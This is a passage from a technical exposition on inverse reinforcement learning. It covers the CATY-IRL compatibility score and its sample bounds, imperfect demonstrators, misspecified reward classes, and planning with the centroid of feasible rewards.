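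With the score C(r), the algorithm classifies individual rewards instead of describing the whole feasible set. Given a reward r and a threshold Δ, it reports whether C(r) is at most Δ. This avoids the difficulty of learning the feasible set in linear MDPs, because a single unusual choice by the expert barely changes their average total reward.

The algorithm, CATY-IRL, works in two stages:

1. It explores the environment without using the demonstrations, in a way that later allows it to estimate the best achievable total for any reward. Exploration methods with this property already exist for both small MDPs and linear ones.
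2. Given a reward, it averages the total that the demonstrations collect, computes the best achievable total from its exploration data, and compares the difference with the threshold.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated scores of all rewards are within ε of the true ones. In a linear MDP with d features and H steps, this takes on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on the number of states. In small MDPs without this structure, exploration takes on the order of H³nk(n + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes for n states and k actions, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

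A user with only a few candidate rewards needs fewer demonstrations. For m rewards in [−1, 1], the user needs 8H² log(4m/δ)/ε² demonstrations. (The proof in the 2025 paper has 2 in place of 8, which is correct for rewards between 0 and 1.) With one reward, 10 steps, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, this is about 3,500 demonstrations.

The threshold also lets the user choose which mistakes to avoid. Accepting rewards with an estimated score up to Δ + ε keeps every reward whose true score is at most Δ, but also admits some that score up to Δ + 2ε. A threshold of Δ − ε admits none above Δ but may reject some below it.

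Logged data can't replace the exploration. Suppose the expert and the logs contain only action a1 in the first state, and nobody has ever tried a2. The score is 1 if a2 leads to a state with reward 1, because the expert missed that reward, and 0 if it leads to a state with reward 0. We could not distinguish the two cases even with infinitely many such logs. For this setting, Lazzati and colleagues report the best and worst scores over all environments that agree with the logs.

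When the assumed class is wrong, compatibility can fail to distinguish the true reward from a wrong one. Shaping changes the best total and the expert's total by the same amount, so it never affects the score. In the two-outcome example, the true reward for a1 and the wrong state-only reward both have D = 0.2, so an expert who takes a1 55% of the time falls short by 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 under either. The zero reward gets a perfect score of 0, while the true reward does not because the expert is deliberately random.

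Relaxing the feasibility condition also doesn't recover a reward that the class excludes. In the three-action example, if an optimal expert chooses a1 for its own sake, a state-only reward is feasible only if s+ and s− are worth the same. A threshold of 0.03 admits every gap between their values from −0.3 to 0.1. The larger set includes rewards that favour either outcome, but none that represent the expert's preference for a1 itself.

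The score is also proportional to the scale of the reward, so any reward becomes acceptable once it is scaled down enough. With 10 steps and a threshold of 0.1, every reward with entries of at most 0.005 in absolute value is acceptable, whatever behaviour it rewards. Lazzati and colleagues also define a multiplicative version of the score, which is one way to approach this problem. They acknowledge that compatibility can't identify the expert's true reward any better than the feasible set can. Their 2024 paper contains no experiments, so it supports CATY-IRL only with theoretical guarantees.

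### Several imperfect demonstrators

An alternative to scoring rewards is to state in advance how imperfect each demonstrator may be, then keep only the rewards that satisfy every resulting constraint. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues do this, writing the allowances for imperfection as ε.

In the two-outcome example, an allowance of 0.1 for the demonstrator who takes a1 55% of the time means that D must lie between −0.18 and 0.22. This range includes the true value of 0.2, but it also includes negative values, so it doesn't determine which action is better. Adding a demonstrator who takes a1 90% of the time, with the same allowance, narrows the range to between −0.11 and 0.22. Adding one who always takes a1, with a declared loss of zero, would rule out the negative values.

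The result is reliable only if the declared allowances are accurate. If the first demonstrator claims a loss of at most 0.05, the range becomes −0.09 to 0.11, which excludes the true reward. The method can't detect this error from an empty feasible set, because the zero reward satisfies every such constraint, however many demonstrators there are.

Lazzati and colleagues allow for an expert whose loss lies between two known values, L and U. With L = 0.05 and U = 0.1, the first demonstrator's D must be between 0.11 and 0.22 or between −0.18 and −0.09. The lower limit excludes the zero reward, so a wrong class can now leave the feasible set empty. But the set is split into two pieces, one for each direction of the preference, and the observer has to know that the demonstrator's loss is at least L.

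### Planning with the centroid

An agent that has to act needs one reward. If every reward in the feasible set seems equally plausible, a natural choice is the centroid, the average of the set. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the agent can find the policy with the highest average total over the set by planning only for the centroid.

The centroid depends on the reward class and on the strong assumption that the feasible rewards are equally plausible. Suppose an optimal expert chooses a1 in the two-outcome example when p = 0.6, and a2's chance of reaching s+ then rises to 0.9. What should the agent do?

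| Rewards considered equally plausible | Centroid: a1, a2, s+, s− | Best action at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four in [−1, 1] | 0.33, −0.33, 0.03, −0.03 | a1 |
| State-only, in [−1, 1] | 0, 0, 0.33, −0.33 | a2 |
| Actions in [−0.1, 0.1], outcomes in [−1, 1] | small for actions, ten times larger for outcomes | a2 |

The demonstrations are the same in all three rows. In the first row, the choice of a1 is mostly evidence about the actions, because their rewards affect D ten times as much as those of the outcomes. Under the state-only class, the same choice is evidence only about the outcomes. The third row allows both explanations, and its class could include the expert's true reward for a1 if that reward were small enough, but its narrower range for action rewards is enough to reverse the recommendation.

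If the expert is optimal and the reward class is convex, the centroid of the feasible rewards always explains the expert's behaviour. It may not do so if the class isn't convex, as with small reward machines or rewards with few switches.

The size of the feasible set limits how accurate any rule for choosing a reward can be. Skalse and Abate note that if two feasible rewards are a distance δ apart, any single choice is at least δ/2 away from one of them. Picking the middle can therefore at best halve the worst error. In a new environment, where the distance can reach 1, even a choice exactly in the middle may be off by 1/2. This assumes that the true reward is in the set. If the class has excluded it, as in the second row of the table when the expert simply likes a1, the error can be as large as 1.
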